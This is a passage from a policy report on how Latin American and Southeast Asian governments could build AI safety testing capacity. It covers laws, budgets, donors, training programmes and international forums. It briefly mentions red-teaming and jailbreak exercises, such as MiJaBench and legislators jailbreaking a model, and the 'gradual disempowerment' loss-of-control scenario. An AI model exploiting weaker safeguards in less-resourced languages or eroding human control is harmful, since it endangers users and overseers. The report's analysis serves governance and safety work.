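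The process also puts little pressure on governments, which, as with ASEAN AI Safe, can easily join and then do nothing. Levy Daniel pointed out that there was no mechanism to make countries keep to the principles they had adopted, and that a new administration might ignore them. The checks every six months covered the progress of the products, not whether a country had changed its laws or practices.

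### What national laws took from Europe

The better-known part of the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans some, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets duties for high-risk uses in areas such as employment and education. A second part applies to the developers of general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

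Latin American legislators have mostly copied the EU's approach of sorting AI systems by risk. Levy Daniel found that it had shaped bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay. It also shaped a bill from Mexico's governing party, Morena, that presents the levels of risk as a traffic light. The Brazilian, Chilean, Colombian, Mexican and Peruvian texts cite the European regulation.

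None of the five Latin American texts sets a threshold based on computing power or model capabilities, addresses loss of control, or establishes an AI safety institute. The closest any of them comes to addressing catastrophic risk is a ban on autonomous weapons, found in the Peruvian rules and the Brazilian bill. Only the Brazilian bill combines provisions on general-purpose models, the concept of systemic risk and a duty to report serious incidents.

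**Peru** passed the region's first AI law in July 2023. Levy Daniel agreed with civil society groups that it was "merely declarative", since it promoted ethical and transparent AI without concrete measures to achieve it. That criticism is now partly out of date, because in September 2025 the government issued a regulation under the law that covers prohibited and high-risk uses. Its provisions became the first binding general rules on AI to take effect in the region. Peru therefore has more AI law in force than Brazil, but its rules concern how organisations use AI and don't create a technical team to test models.

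Chile's government introduced its AI bill in May 2024. As introduced, the bill gave oversight to the data protection agency and provided for a technical council, which would have brought experts into government to advise but not to test models. Colombia's government proposed bill number 043 in 2025. Like the Mexican bill, it follows the European risk levels and has no special rules for frontier models.

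Most of the region's bills were vague, and Levy Daniel expected most of them to fail. A Costa Rican bill, for example, which Levy Daniel says ChatGPT wrote in full, calls for periodic audits of algorithms but doesn't say who would carry them out or how.

There are reasonable grounds for copying only the first part. A regulator in Lima can inspect a Peruvian hospital or bank, just as Vietnam's can inspect a Vietnamese one. It would have much more trouble making a Californian company hand over an unreleased model, and it lacks the bargaining power of the EU's far larger market. The worst documented harms in the region also came from public welfare and policing systems, which rules on use are meant to cover. Even the EU has had trouble applying its rules on use and has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

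A government can take several useful measures without having power over foreign companies. It can test models that anyone can download and collect incident reports from local organisations that use AI. Both would give its experts findings to present at international meetings. Some bills leave out the parts of the European system that a small country would struggle to enforce, but they also leave out testing and incident reporting, the parts that would help most with participation in international networks.

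Access Now, a digital rights group that Levy Daniel cites, argues that sorting AI systems by risk is incompatible with human rights because it lets companies put those rights at some risk if they meet certain requirements. Levy Daniel would prefer a rights-based approach, with compulsory assessments of a system's impact on human rights. This approach would probably catch more of the harm done by a welfare agency's scoring system, but it would also increase the need for technical staff, because an official can't judge an impact assessment without understanding how the system behaves.

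### Brazil's unfinished law

Brazil has the most detailed proposal. Bill 2338/2023 grew out of about three years of discussion, including about a dozen public hearings, and the Senate passed it in December 2024. Levy Daniel singled it out because it has a section on safety, with duties on transparency, documentation and evaluation, and a detailed method for assessing an algorithm's impact. Most other bills in the region included these only as principles.

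Article 42 of the Brazilian bill deals with serious incidents. If the bill becomes law, Brazilian officials would start to receive reports of what goes wrong when organisations use AI in Portuguese. Few other governments, apart from Portugal's, could collect such reports. Malaysia plans to have both incident reports and an institute that could act on them, but the Brazilian bill provides only for the reports, so the data protection authority and sector regulators would have to find their own testers.

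The bill was also constitutionally weak because a senator proposed it, and only the president may propose laws that create bodies within the executive. A court could have struck down the parts that set up an oversight system. The government responded in December 2025 with a companion bill, 6237/2025. The Brazilian Report's *Lula presents Congress with AI bill* describes it as an attempt by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva to settle an institutional dispute. The new bill would create a national system to coordinate AI development, oversight and governance, and leave the most sensitive restrictions to Bill 2338.

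Bill 2338 contains most of the duties, so if Congress passed only the companion bill, Brazil would have a structure for governing AI but few rules to enforce. The companion would provide a sounder legal basis for the authorities that enforce those duties. Without it, companies could challenge the authority of whoever received their incident reports.

Legislators were hurrying to finish Bill 2338 when the companion arrived, but by July 2026 the Chamber of Deputies had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026)). While the general law remained undecided, companies had to comply with the electoral court's own strict rules on AI in the campaign.

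On 1 October, three days before the first round of the elections, the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No Chamber vote seems to have been publicly reported by early December. The bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber amends it, so it looks unlikely to become law before the new Congress sits in February 2027.

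Congress also has a newer bill, 846/2026, on AI in the public sector. If it gives independent auditors enough access to records, it could matter more than Bill 2338 for the welfare and policing systems they have struggled to examine.

### The Paris pledge and the nearest existing bodies

Brazil reportedly announced at the Paris summit in February 2025 that it would create an AI safety institute focused on environmental applications. An official text of this pledge is hard to find, and the summit's joint statement, which Brazil signed, does not include it. Nearly two years after the summit, there is no public sign of an institute, a budget or a director. People in Brasília were still expecting news in 2026. Two Brazilian think tanks have proposed a body known as AISO.

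The reported focus raises a further doubt, because an organisation could use AI to monitor forests, or measure the energy use of data centres, without ever testing whether a model is dangerous. That work could be valuable, but the organisation would be an AI safety institute mainly in name, and the members of NAAIMES might not accept it as equivalent to their own institutes.

The rest of the region is no further along, but some countries have organisations that could take on part of the work.

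Inmetro, Brazil's national metrology institute, has an AI centre. Inmetro maintains the country's measurement standards and accredits laboratories, so it has experience in judging whether a test is reliable. The American institute belongs to a similar agency, NIST, and NAAIMES has moved towards the science of measurement since December 2025. However, there is little public information about Inmetro's AI centre and no indication that it has tested frontier models. The team at the Federal University of Goiás that built MiJaBench has experience in attacking models, which a metrology institute may lack, but it has no government mandate.

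Chile's CENIA is the other obvious candidate. It already coordinates the Latam-GPT project, and its regional index was the 2024 roadmap's evidence that Latin America has few computing centres. CENIA's recent agreement with UNESCO, though, covers training programmes, AI literacy and ethical standards (Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards*).

CENIA would face a conflict of interest as a tester because it leads the development of Latam-GPT, the region's best-known model. It could test foreign models without much difficulty, but the Chilean government would need another organization to test Latam-GPT or at least check the results.

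## Funding and trained people

An organisation to check Latam-GPT independently, a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur or an institute in Hanoi would each need a yearly budget and staff who already know how to test models. Published budgets give a fair idea of the cost, but the supply of people is harder to judge. Both regions have interested students and few senior researchers, and there are no good counts of either.

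### What an institute costs

The usual estimate of about $10 million a year and a few dozen staff goes back at least to CSIS in 2024. Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeated it as an average in 2026 without giving a source. The $10 million figure was too low for an average even in 2024, because Britain had about $65 million. If the other nine members had spent $10 million each, the average would have been $15.5 million.

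Britain has since moved further ahead. Its science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million (about $80 million) for each following year up to 2029–30, to maintain its existing work. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though it isn't clear over how many years. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, according to veda.ng.

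The smaller institutes are closer to the usual figure, as far as their announcements allow a comparison. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* CSIS converted that to about US$36 million but found no stated period for the spending. If spread over five years, it would be about US$7 million a year. Australia has committed A$29.9 million, according to the website hey.paris, which also gives no period. The Legal Wire reported that Japan's institute had roughly 30 staff in December 2025, when the government planned to double the number.

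A budget of $10 million a year is a reasonable estimate for a small institute in a rich country, but far too low for one like Britain's, which tests the strongest models before release. In much of Latin America and Southeast Asia it may be too high, because wages are lower. In its funding appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow*, the volunteer-run Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub budgets $3,000 a month for a full-time senior post. At that rate, 25 people would cost $900,000 a year. An institute would cost more, because the posts in the appeal are for organisers, and engineers who can test frontier models can earn more abroad. It would also need compute and secure offices.

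### Public money in the two regions

Singapore is the only country in either region with a clear public budget for this work, and even there the AI safety institute's share is hard to separate. The Digital Trust Centre, which hosts the institute, has a S$50 million state grant that began in October 2022. The Edge Markets reported when the government announced the grant that it would run for five years. That comes to S$10 million, or almost US$8 million, a year for the whole centre, which took on the institute only in 2024. Unless the government added money later, the institute costs less than the figure usually cited for it.

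The grant should run out in late 2027, during Singapore's year as ASEAN chair. A replacement seems likely. The government has promised more than S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, according to The Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026).

Elsewhere in Southeast Asia there is little to count, since neither Malaysia's planned institute nor ASEAN AI Safe has a published budget.

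Brazil has the most funding in Latin America. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million over several years, and oversight covers much more than testing advanced models. An institute costing $10 million a year would take roughly 1% of the plan's yearly spending. Brazil could evidently afford one, so its lack of an institute reflects its priorities more than a shortage of money. The same can't be said of Honduras or Laos, where $10 million a year would probably be a large part of all public research spending.

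The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research in general but have no identifiable programmes for AI safety. Public spending on safety looks smaller than it is because some of it is not budgeted as safety spending. For example, Brazilian taxpayers helped to pay for MiJaBench through the Federal University of Goiás, which is public, and the University of Buenos Aires hosts students who do safety research.

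### Philanthropy and aid

Outside Singapore, most of the money that donors or governments explicitly labelled as AI safety funding came from abroad. The main donor in Latin America has been Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. A 2026 estimate put its support for building up the field in the region at roughly $800,000. Its grant records add up to nearly twice that:

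| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, 2023 | $301,197 | Residential programme for Brazilian students | Closed |
| Condor Camp, 2024 | $652,465 | The same | Closed |
| Programme at ITAM, a university in Mexico City | $390,155 | Research on catastrophic risks from AI | Closed |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | $110,000 | AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America | Active |
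| AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), 2025 | $77,000 | Research scholarships in Buenos Aires | Second round |
| **Total** | **$1,530,817** | | |

The figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2024), its other grant pages and, for AISAR, Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025). Two of the grants were only partly for Latin America, because the Observatorio also works on the EU and Open Philanthropy described the ITAM programme as global. Even without those two, the total is just over $1 million. That total also excludes $653,072 that Open Philanthropy gave to Tlön, which translates material on AI safety and other global risks.

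About 88% of the money in the table went to the two programmes that have since closed, Condor Camp and the programme at ITAM. Condor Camp brought students together to discuss existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The ITAM programme included the AI Futures Fellowship. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) describes eight weeks in Mexico City with a mentor, after which most fellows were to produce a research report. It isn't clear why either programme ended. Former participants may still be working in the field.

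At the first NAAIMES meeting, in November 2024, the US aid agency USAID offered $3.8 million for AI safety work in partner countries, according to SIIA (2024), an American software industry association. That was about two and a half times the total in the table, although it was for partner countries around the world. Two months later the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and in July 2025 it shut USAID as a separate agency and moved the remaining programmes to the State Department. It is unclear whether any of the $3.8 million reached a partner country before then, and USAID can no longer renew any that did.

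The United Nations bodies have not filled the gap in funding and trained people. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the first Global Dialogue that commitments on AI governance needed financing and measurable progress. The Dialogue has no fund for building institutes or training testers.

### The risks of foreign money

Relying on one donor is risky. The charitable fund of the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, was a major backer of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who worry about AI. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the money disappeared. Effective altruist groups in Latin America had to cancel their outreach and had no local donor to turn to.

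A smaller change in a donor's preferences can have the same effect. Arkose, a group that contacted machine learning researchers about AI safety, decided to close when it had little money left and couldn't tell what funders wanted. People who had spoken with its staff gave good feedback, but Arkose says funders gave it very little feedback. Small groups in Manila or Bogotá depend on the same kind of donor and are further from where donors make decisions.

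Foreign money also raises doubts about whose priorities a programme serves. Public debate on AI in Latin America is mostly about bias, jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign technology, but the largest grants were for programmes on catastrophic or existential risk. Critics argue that this focus draws money and attention away from the harm AI systems already do. A university or ministry may hesitate to work with a group that looks like the local branch of an American movement. Without such partners, the group finds it harder to attract local money and stays dependent on its donor.

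Donors exert this influence mainly by choosing what to fund. The AISAR grant, for example, came through a call for projects that prepare people to deal with risks from "transformative AI", so a proposal on welfare algorithms would have been a poor fit.

Foreign-funded groups can still set their own agendas. AI Safety Diliman, a group in the Philippines, has support from the foreign organisations Kairos and BERI, and Kairos also funds the hub in Buenos Aires. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) describes three of AI Safety Diliman's projects. One tests how the wording and language of a prompt affect language models' answers to questions about the impeachment of Sara Duterte. Another brings call-centre workers together to discuss how AI tools affect their targets and how employers monitor them. The third asks how countries that use frontier models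 without building them can turn safety principles into enforceable law. All three start from Philippine problems, and the third also addresses the donors' usual concerns.

### Courses and research in Latin America

BAISH began in 2024 and describes itself as the largest AI safety hub in Latin America, with over 250 people in its WhatsApp group. It has run eight rounds of a course from the British training organisation BlueDot Impact, four other courses, and a research workshop in which members try to reproduce recent safety papers in code. These have had more than 80 participants in total.

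A few of them go on to AISAR, which grew out of the same community. Advanced students at the University of Buenos Aires spend six months working with a mentor on a research project in areas such as evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Six people took part in the second half of 2025, and the next round has 15 places. According to BAISH, scholars get $600 a month and a budget for compute. In *Cash runway while I go through interviews/wait for OpenPhil's grant decision*, a funding appeal on Manifund, a Buenos Aires researcher put basic living costs at $1,500 a month. If that is typical, the stipend covers 40% of a scholar's basic living costs. The programme is part-time, so scholars can earn money elsewhere, but those with family support will find it easier to accept a place.

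People around the hub have published on several mainstream AI safety topics, including whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, how debates between models could help people supervise them, and how to make tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers more reliable. Established researchers abroad co-wrote some of the papers, but much of the work is short and came out of hackathons or conference workshops. For example, BAISH lists *Table Top Agents*, a hackathon project by Luca De Leo that uses AI to explore governance scenarios faster. Latin American universities have strong machine learning groups, but apparently no permanent laboratory for technical AI safety where a student could turn such a project into several years of work.

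Sixteen volunteers run BAISH, and its appeal lists four grants worth $60,500 in total. The money it had received covered day-to-day costs, but the grant contracts barred spending it on salaries. The directors therefore donated their own money to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers. The group was asking for $27,000 to fund one and a half senior posts for six months, whereas one British institute spends about £60 million a year.

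Volunteers in Colombia have a similar problem. Apart Research, a group that organises AI safety competitions, held a 48-hour hackathon with 17 local hubs across Latin America, Africa and Asia. The Bogotá organiser's account, *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, includes a full budget. The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 for each of the 33 people who came. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, only two had published on AI safety. Even so, the hub's teams won four of the 13 awards and honourable mentions given across 216 entries.

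That result is encouraging, but the hackathon's organisers had reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, so Colombian teams didn't have to beat every entry from Asia and Africa. The hub also had mentors available all weekend, which its organiser believes no other hub had. A good weekend project shows that newcomers can learn quickly, but not that they could run a government's tests.

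The organiser concluded that the main constraint was time, rather than talent or money. The event was cheap and drew 179 applicants, but the organiser had a full-time job and could only work on it at night and at weekends. This seems to understate the role of money. The proposed solution was funding for a full-time post, so organisers lack time largely because there is too little money for salaries.

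The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) connects these groups. It started in June 2025 because its founders considered local efforts "isolated, underfunded, or disconnected from the global conversation". LANAIS promised a public map of organisations and researchers, career guides and occasional events. Of the nine board members listed on its website, four are from Brazil, two from Colombia, and one each from Argentina, Chile and Ecuador. Two ordinary members are from Mexico. LANAIS is a network of individuals and has no formal connection to the ministers' working group.

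### Training in Southeast Asia

In Singapore, the government funds much of the kind of work that volunteers do in Buenos Aires. The Digital Trust Centre aims to train 100 researchers, according to OpenGov Asia. The target covers digital trust as a whole, so the number who will work on AI safety is unknown. But the trainees train within a permanent institution, and some could move straight into the safety institute.

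The Philippines has had the most visible independent programme. WhiteBox Research started in Manila in August 2023 and ran a five-month, part-time fellowship in interpretability. Fellows met for eight hours on most Saturdays. It chose 13 people from 53 applicants for the first round, and ten continued to the research phase. Their average age was 21. Those who finished received about $178 for the five months, less than a third of what AISAR pays per month.

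Four fellows and an adviser soon took third place in an international hackathon with a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions. Another fellow was on a team that won a different hackathon. These are early signs from a small, carefully selected group that included winners of international mathematics and computing competitions, so a larger programme would probably have more mixed results.

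WhiteBox paid for the first round of the fellowship with $72,490 from two foreign sources, then sought $136,240 to run a second. It warned it might have to shrink if it couldn't raise at least $86,400. WhiteBox was still active in October 2024, but it is unclear whether the fellowship continues. AI Safety Diliman held the final event of its first programme in May 2026, so Manila still has at least one group.

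AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, works mainly with officials. It held roundtables in Jakarta and then Manila that year. WhiteBox and DOST-ASTI, a Philippine government research institute, supported the Manila roundtable, according to the institute's notice *AI Safety* (2024). Six roundtables contributed to Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*, a report on 11 countries. AI Safety Asia also trains legislators. In a session described in its *Building National Capacity*, participants learn how language models work and try to jailbreak one. This training could help parliaments ask whether a planned institute has enough technical staff, though it won't qualify legislators to test models.

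Vietnam had three of the 17 hackathon hubs, in Hanoi, Da Nang and Ho Chi Minh City, and they produced 17 projects. Da Nang's only project finished in the top 5%, and one from Ho Chi Minh City received an honourable mention. Vietnam therefore has people who want to do this work. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore had no hubs. University groups like the one in Buenos Aires are hard to find in Vietnam, Indonesia or Singapore, though student groups often have little public presence.

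### Whether money would produce the people

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage of AI auditors in the Global South is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". They say people would train as auditors if development banks and foundations made independent evaluation a condition of their funding. They point to Britain, where the government counted 524 firms that sell services to check AI systems and employ more than 12,500 people. Their organisation carries out such audits, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their experience supports it. A development bank paid for the one Latin American audit they were able to publish in full, and they say scattered funding often kept them from using a consistent method.

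Applicant numbers at the training programmes support the argument for funding beginners. The Bogotá programme had more than five applicants for every person who attended, and the Manila programme had four for every place. More money would pay for more places, and some of the people who filled them would do good work within months.

Producing senior staff would take much longer. BAISH names seniority and time as its two main limits, and the oldest AI safety groups in Latin America date only from 2022. People who have led evaluations of frontier models have usually learned to do so inside a company or an institute, and Singapore has the only such institute in the two regions. A new institute elsewhere would have to borrow experienced people, attract them back from abroad or wait several years while its staff learned. Six months of funding doesn't help much with any of these.

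### Emigration, compute, language and travel

Writers often mention these four barriers, but there are few figures on how much each one limits the two regions.

The best-known figure on emigration is from the think tank MacroPolo, which Okolo and Raji cite as estimating that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. The 2023 figure is global, so it includes Europeans and Chinese who move to the United States. It doesn't measure how many Brazilians or Indonesians leave, or how many of them work on safety. Okolo and Raji also cite 2021 research that named São Paulo, Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok and Jakarta among the emerging centres for AI, so the movement may not all be in one direction.

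BAISH has helped at least five members into full-time AI safety jobs, with employers such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. It has placed another 20 in training or research programmes run by others. The named employers are foreign, but this doesn't show that members are emigrating, since some of the five may work from Buenos Aires.

A lack of compute limits some kinds of work much more than others. Okolo and Raji note that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres and that training a leading model could cost $1 billion by 2027, but no institute in either region needs to train one. Testing a finished model costs far less, and a university team did so for MiJaBench. Interpretability research on the largest open models needs more hardware, because the researcher has to run the model and record what happens inside it. For unreleased models,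 the obstacle is getting the company's permission.

**Language** is a barrier to joining some programmes. The 13-week course in Buenos Aires, a Spanish-speaking city, asks for "a good level of English", according to BAISH. Much of the reading is in English, as are many university degrees in AI worldwide. WhiteBox gave Manila's English-speaking population as one reason for starting there. These requirements exclude some people, but there is no published count. At least one donor has funded work on the problem, giving Tlön more than eight times what it gave AISAR in 2025. Translation helps beginners most, because a researcher who wants to take part in a NAAIMES discussion or comment on the *International AI Safety Report* still has to work in English.

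There is even less evidence on **visas**. In June 2025 the United States suspended most visitor and student visas for citizens of Cuba, Laos, Myanmar and Venezuela, with exceptions for diplomats and UN delegates. That would keep many researchers from those countries out of American conferences, but their governments could still attend the Global Dialogue in New York. For the other countries in the two regions, there seem to be no figures on how many AI safety researchers were refused a visa or gave up on a trip. WhiteBox listed the Philippines' relaxed visa rules as an advantage because foreign mentors and students could come to Manila. Holding more meetings in the regions would avoid part of the problem.

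Travel costs are easier to see. Sixteen Argentines went to an effective altruism conference in London in May 2026, and BAISH had to help pay for some of them. For the New Delhi summit in February 2026, AI Safety Asia asked donors for $60,000 to organise one 55-minute session on how Asian governments should handle AI emergencies, along with two or three follow-up calls and a short memo. Half of the money was for staff and contractors, and most of the rest was for the activities themselves. Ministries that send officials to summits also need staff time. An official needs weeks to read the drafts and talk to other delegations, and a small ministry may have only one person who can do it.

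General claims about limited resources are weaker evidence than budgets like this one. Brookings' *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, for example, refers to the "likely resource constraints" of many countries and to low levels of AI literacy. Both are plausible, but Singapore and Laos differ so much in resources and AI literacy that a claim about the whole region doesn't help either government plan.

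### What researchers abroad can do

Some Latin Americans in the field think talented people should leave the region. The companies that build frontier models and the governments with the most influence over them are in the United States, China and Europe, so a Chilean researcher may reduce the risks to Chile more by working in London than in Santiago. On this view, emigration is a loss only if the researcher stops contributing, and a local programme that sends its best students abroad has succeeded.

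Some people who went abroad have still helped from there. Juan Felipe Ceron, a Colombian who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave the closing talk at the Bogotá hackathon by video, and three other mentors advised the teams online from Europe. WhiteBox's co-founder Brian Tan reported that its first money came through Renan Araujo. Araujo, a Brazilian at IAPS, a think tank abroad, chose to support this Manila programme although it was outside his own region.

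How much researchers abroad can do for a government depends on the body it wants to join. They can hold seats that go to individuals, as Alvitta Ottley does on the UN Scientific Panel, and a government could presumably nominate a citizen who works in London to the Expert Advisory Panel. To join NAAIMES, a government needs an office that can run joint tests. Researchers abroad can train the office's staff and review its first results, but they can't replace the office. They could return to lead it if a government offered them a post lasting longer than a six-month grant.

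## Political priorities, rivalries and the case for staying out

A government has to want a safety institute before it can offer anyone a lasting post there. Brazil has the money for one but has not built it. Some officials and campaigners think that work on frontier models is a poor use of a country's few specialists. Some governments also care as much about whether the United States or China runs an AI body as about what the body does.

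### The arguments over taking part

A ministry with one AI specialist can send that person to a meeting on loss of control over AI or have them check the software that decides who gets welfare, but will struggle to do both. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that talk of human extinction takes attention, money and legitimacy away from people whom AI systems already harm. In Latin America and Southeast Asia, the argument is also about dependence on foreign companies, which own the leading models and most of the data centres. A country that studies those companies' future products is arguably working on its suppliers' problems before its own.

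Two coalitions put a strong version of this case to the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) summarises their joint statement, in which 45 organisations in one coalition and 26 in the other complain that AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They want all governments to halt the sale and use of the AI systems most dangerous to human rights, including spyware, social scoring and tools that identify people from a distance by their faces or bodies. They also want a binding UN treaty on transnational companies and a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries. Borrowing a principle from climate negotiations, they argue that countries have different responsibilities and that global commitments should help pay for locally led AI in the South.

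The coalitions sent this statement to a UN meeting, so they support taking part in at least some international forums. They want a different agenda, one that favours the UN bodies over NAAIMES. Such a moratorium would also create work for testers, because someone would have to establish whether a particular system falls under it. The critics are right about the burden on a small ministry, though, and a government could defensibly assign its only specialist to welfare software first.

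Others see the same dependence as a reason to take part. A country that imports its AI is exposed to its failures but has no say in how carefully a company tested a model before release. Where safeguards are weaker in Portuguese or Khmer, the danger extends beyond Brazil or Cambodia, because an attacker anywhere can write prompts in those languages.

The US Commerce Department gave importers a stronger reason for concern in June 2026, when it forced the American company Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Washington gave no warning and has since reversed the decision, according to Simanjuntak's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026). India asked for reassurance that it wouldn't happen again, and European leaders cited the episode as a reason to depend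 less on American models. A foreign bank or hospital that relied on either model would have had to replace it immediately.

A seat in NAAIMES would not have prevented this, because the group has no power over export decisions. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman (2026) argues more generally that the design of institutions can't be separated from the distribution of power. A few private companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, while states keep their power over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs. If that is right, Indonesia may get more influence from its minerals than from its comments on a scientific report.

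But a government needs to know what to ask for in return for its minerals. Simanjuntak suggests that ASEAN members could together demand advance notice before Washington restricts access to frontier models. Officials who had worked with such models would be better at negotiating this. Staying out also leaves other states to draft the rules. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7, a group of seven rich industrial countries, were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none.

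Supporters of a small technical network can accept all of this and still want it to stay small. Ten institutes with similar skills can discuss how to run a test, whereas 193 governments would first argue about what AI governance is for. Maas points to the history of arms control, where expert communities framed new technologies in ways that governments later turned into norms. Chesterman notes that this approach means letting "smaller, informal, and like-minded groups" settle the norms, even if the wider system becomes more fragmented. Chesterman, a former principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, also recalls that when the UN discussed the matter in 2024, there was no appetite or money for anything ambitious.

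The difference in speed is smaller than this argument suggests. Governments agreed to link their institutes in May 2024, and NAAIMES completed its first best-practice guide 26 months later. They promised the UN Scientific Panel in September 2024, and its preliminary report came out about 21 months later. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NAAIMES, whose members also ran three joint tests in that time, while the panel only reviewed existing research. A small group seems better at running experiments, but it hasn't clearly been faster at agreeing on a text. Chesterman raises the further problem that norms may not have enough time to spread from a small group to everyone else.

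One argument links dependence on foreign technology to the loss of human control over AI. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and other researchers described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control without any AI system seizing it. In their account, companies and governments hand more of their work to AI because each step saves money. They then need fewer workers and officials, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. Much of this is familiar in Latin America, where economists have argued since the mid-twentieth century that countries exporting raw materials and importing technology lose power over their own economies. A tax office that can't operate without a foreign AI model has lost some control both to AI and to a foreign supplier.

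The two worries overlap only in part. Replacing a Californian model with one from São Paulo would make Brazil less dependent on foreigners, but it would not make Brazil's own workers and officials any more necessary. The existing tests would also miss much of the problem. A joint exercise can show how a model answers a prompt, but not whether an agency could still do its job if the model were switched off. A government persuaded by this argument has good reason both to join the technical talks and to ask for other kinds of tests there.

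### Joining, building in parallel and reshaping

Latin Americans who work on AI safety have generally joined existing institutions, built their own, or reworked foreign methods.

Joining means sending talented people to laboratories, fellowships and think tanks in rich countries to contribute to global research. This is the quickest strategy because the institutions already exist, but those institutions choose the research questions, and the people sent often stay abroad. The equivalent for a government is a seat in an international network, such as Singapore's in NAAIMES.

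People who prefer to build in parallel think a country can't shape what it doesn't possess, so it needs its own models, compute and institutions. Latam-GPT and the alliance launched in Madrid are examples of this approach. It is the most expensive option, and it provides only partial independence, since Latam-GPT is built on a Meta model and at least one version of SEA-LION is built on a Google one.

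Brazilians have a name for the third strategy, *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. The writer Oswald de Andrade and other modernists of the 1920s argued that Brazilian artists should digest European art and make something of their own from it, rather than copy or reject it. MiJaBench is a good example. It applied red-teaming, a standard method at frontier companies, to Portuguese and to the minority groups that Brazilians insult, and found a weakness that matters to developers everywhere.

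Reshaping seems the most appealing of the three strategies because it promises both local usefulness and foreign influence, but it depends on foreigners noticing the work. At least one other team building a Portuguese benchmark had overlooked MiJaBench. A Brazilian seat in a technical body would give such work a better chance of changing how others test. Singapore has in effect used all three strategies, with a seat, a model and its own red-teaming challenges, but few governments in either region could pay for that. For most of them, a good test in a neglected language is the cheapest way to start.

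### The vote on the UN Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel without a vote in August 2025. When it appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, so support was overwhelming among those that took part but not universal.

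The Americans objected to the UN's role as well as to the selection. Their representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate" and that the United States won't cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whose ties to a state-owned bank it saw as a possible conflict of interest, according to the United Nations.

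Several Latin American governments defended the panel. Mexico praised the balance of the list and regretted the vote. Uruguay did the same on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, which had wanted a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" selection and welcomed the list (Group of 77, 2026). Paraguay, a member of the Group of 77, voted against the list its own bloc had just endorsed.

Paraguay does not appear to have explained its UN vote. The UN's account of the meeting includes no Paraguayan statement, and no later one seems to be public. The most likely explanation is Paraguay's closeness to the Trump administration. In December 2025 its foreign minister signed a security agreement in Washington. In a letter published by NODAL (2026), critics asked Paraguay's Congress to examine the agreement's effects on sovereignty. Three weeks after the UN vote, Paraguay joined an American-led declaration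 against drug trafficking (RANE's *U.S. and Allies Agree on Aggressive Approach Against Latin American Drug Trafficking* (2026)). It had also joined Argentina in rejecting a regional summit declaration that criticised Donald Trump's migration policies, though both governments said they objected because the summit hadn't adopted it by consensus (El Cronista's *Argentina acusó a la CELAC de quebrar sus reglas*).

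This evidence is circumstantial, and none of it is about AI. Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica joined the same declaration on drug trafficking, yet none voted against the panel or abstained. Costa Rica had helped negotiate the panel's creation. Friendship with Washington therefore doesn't fully account for Paraguay's vote. Paraguay also doesn't seem to oppose international AI texts in general, since it signed the New Delhi declaration.

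### Brazil, Argentina and changes of government

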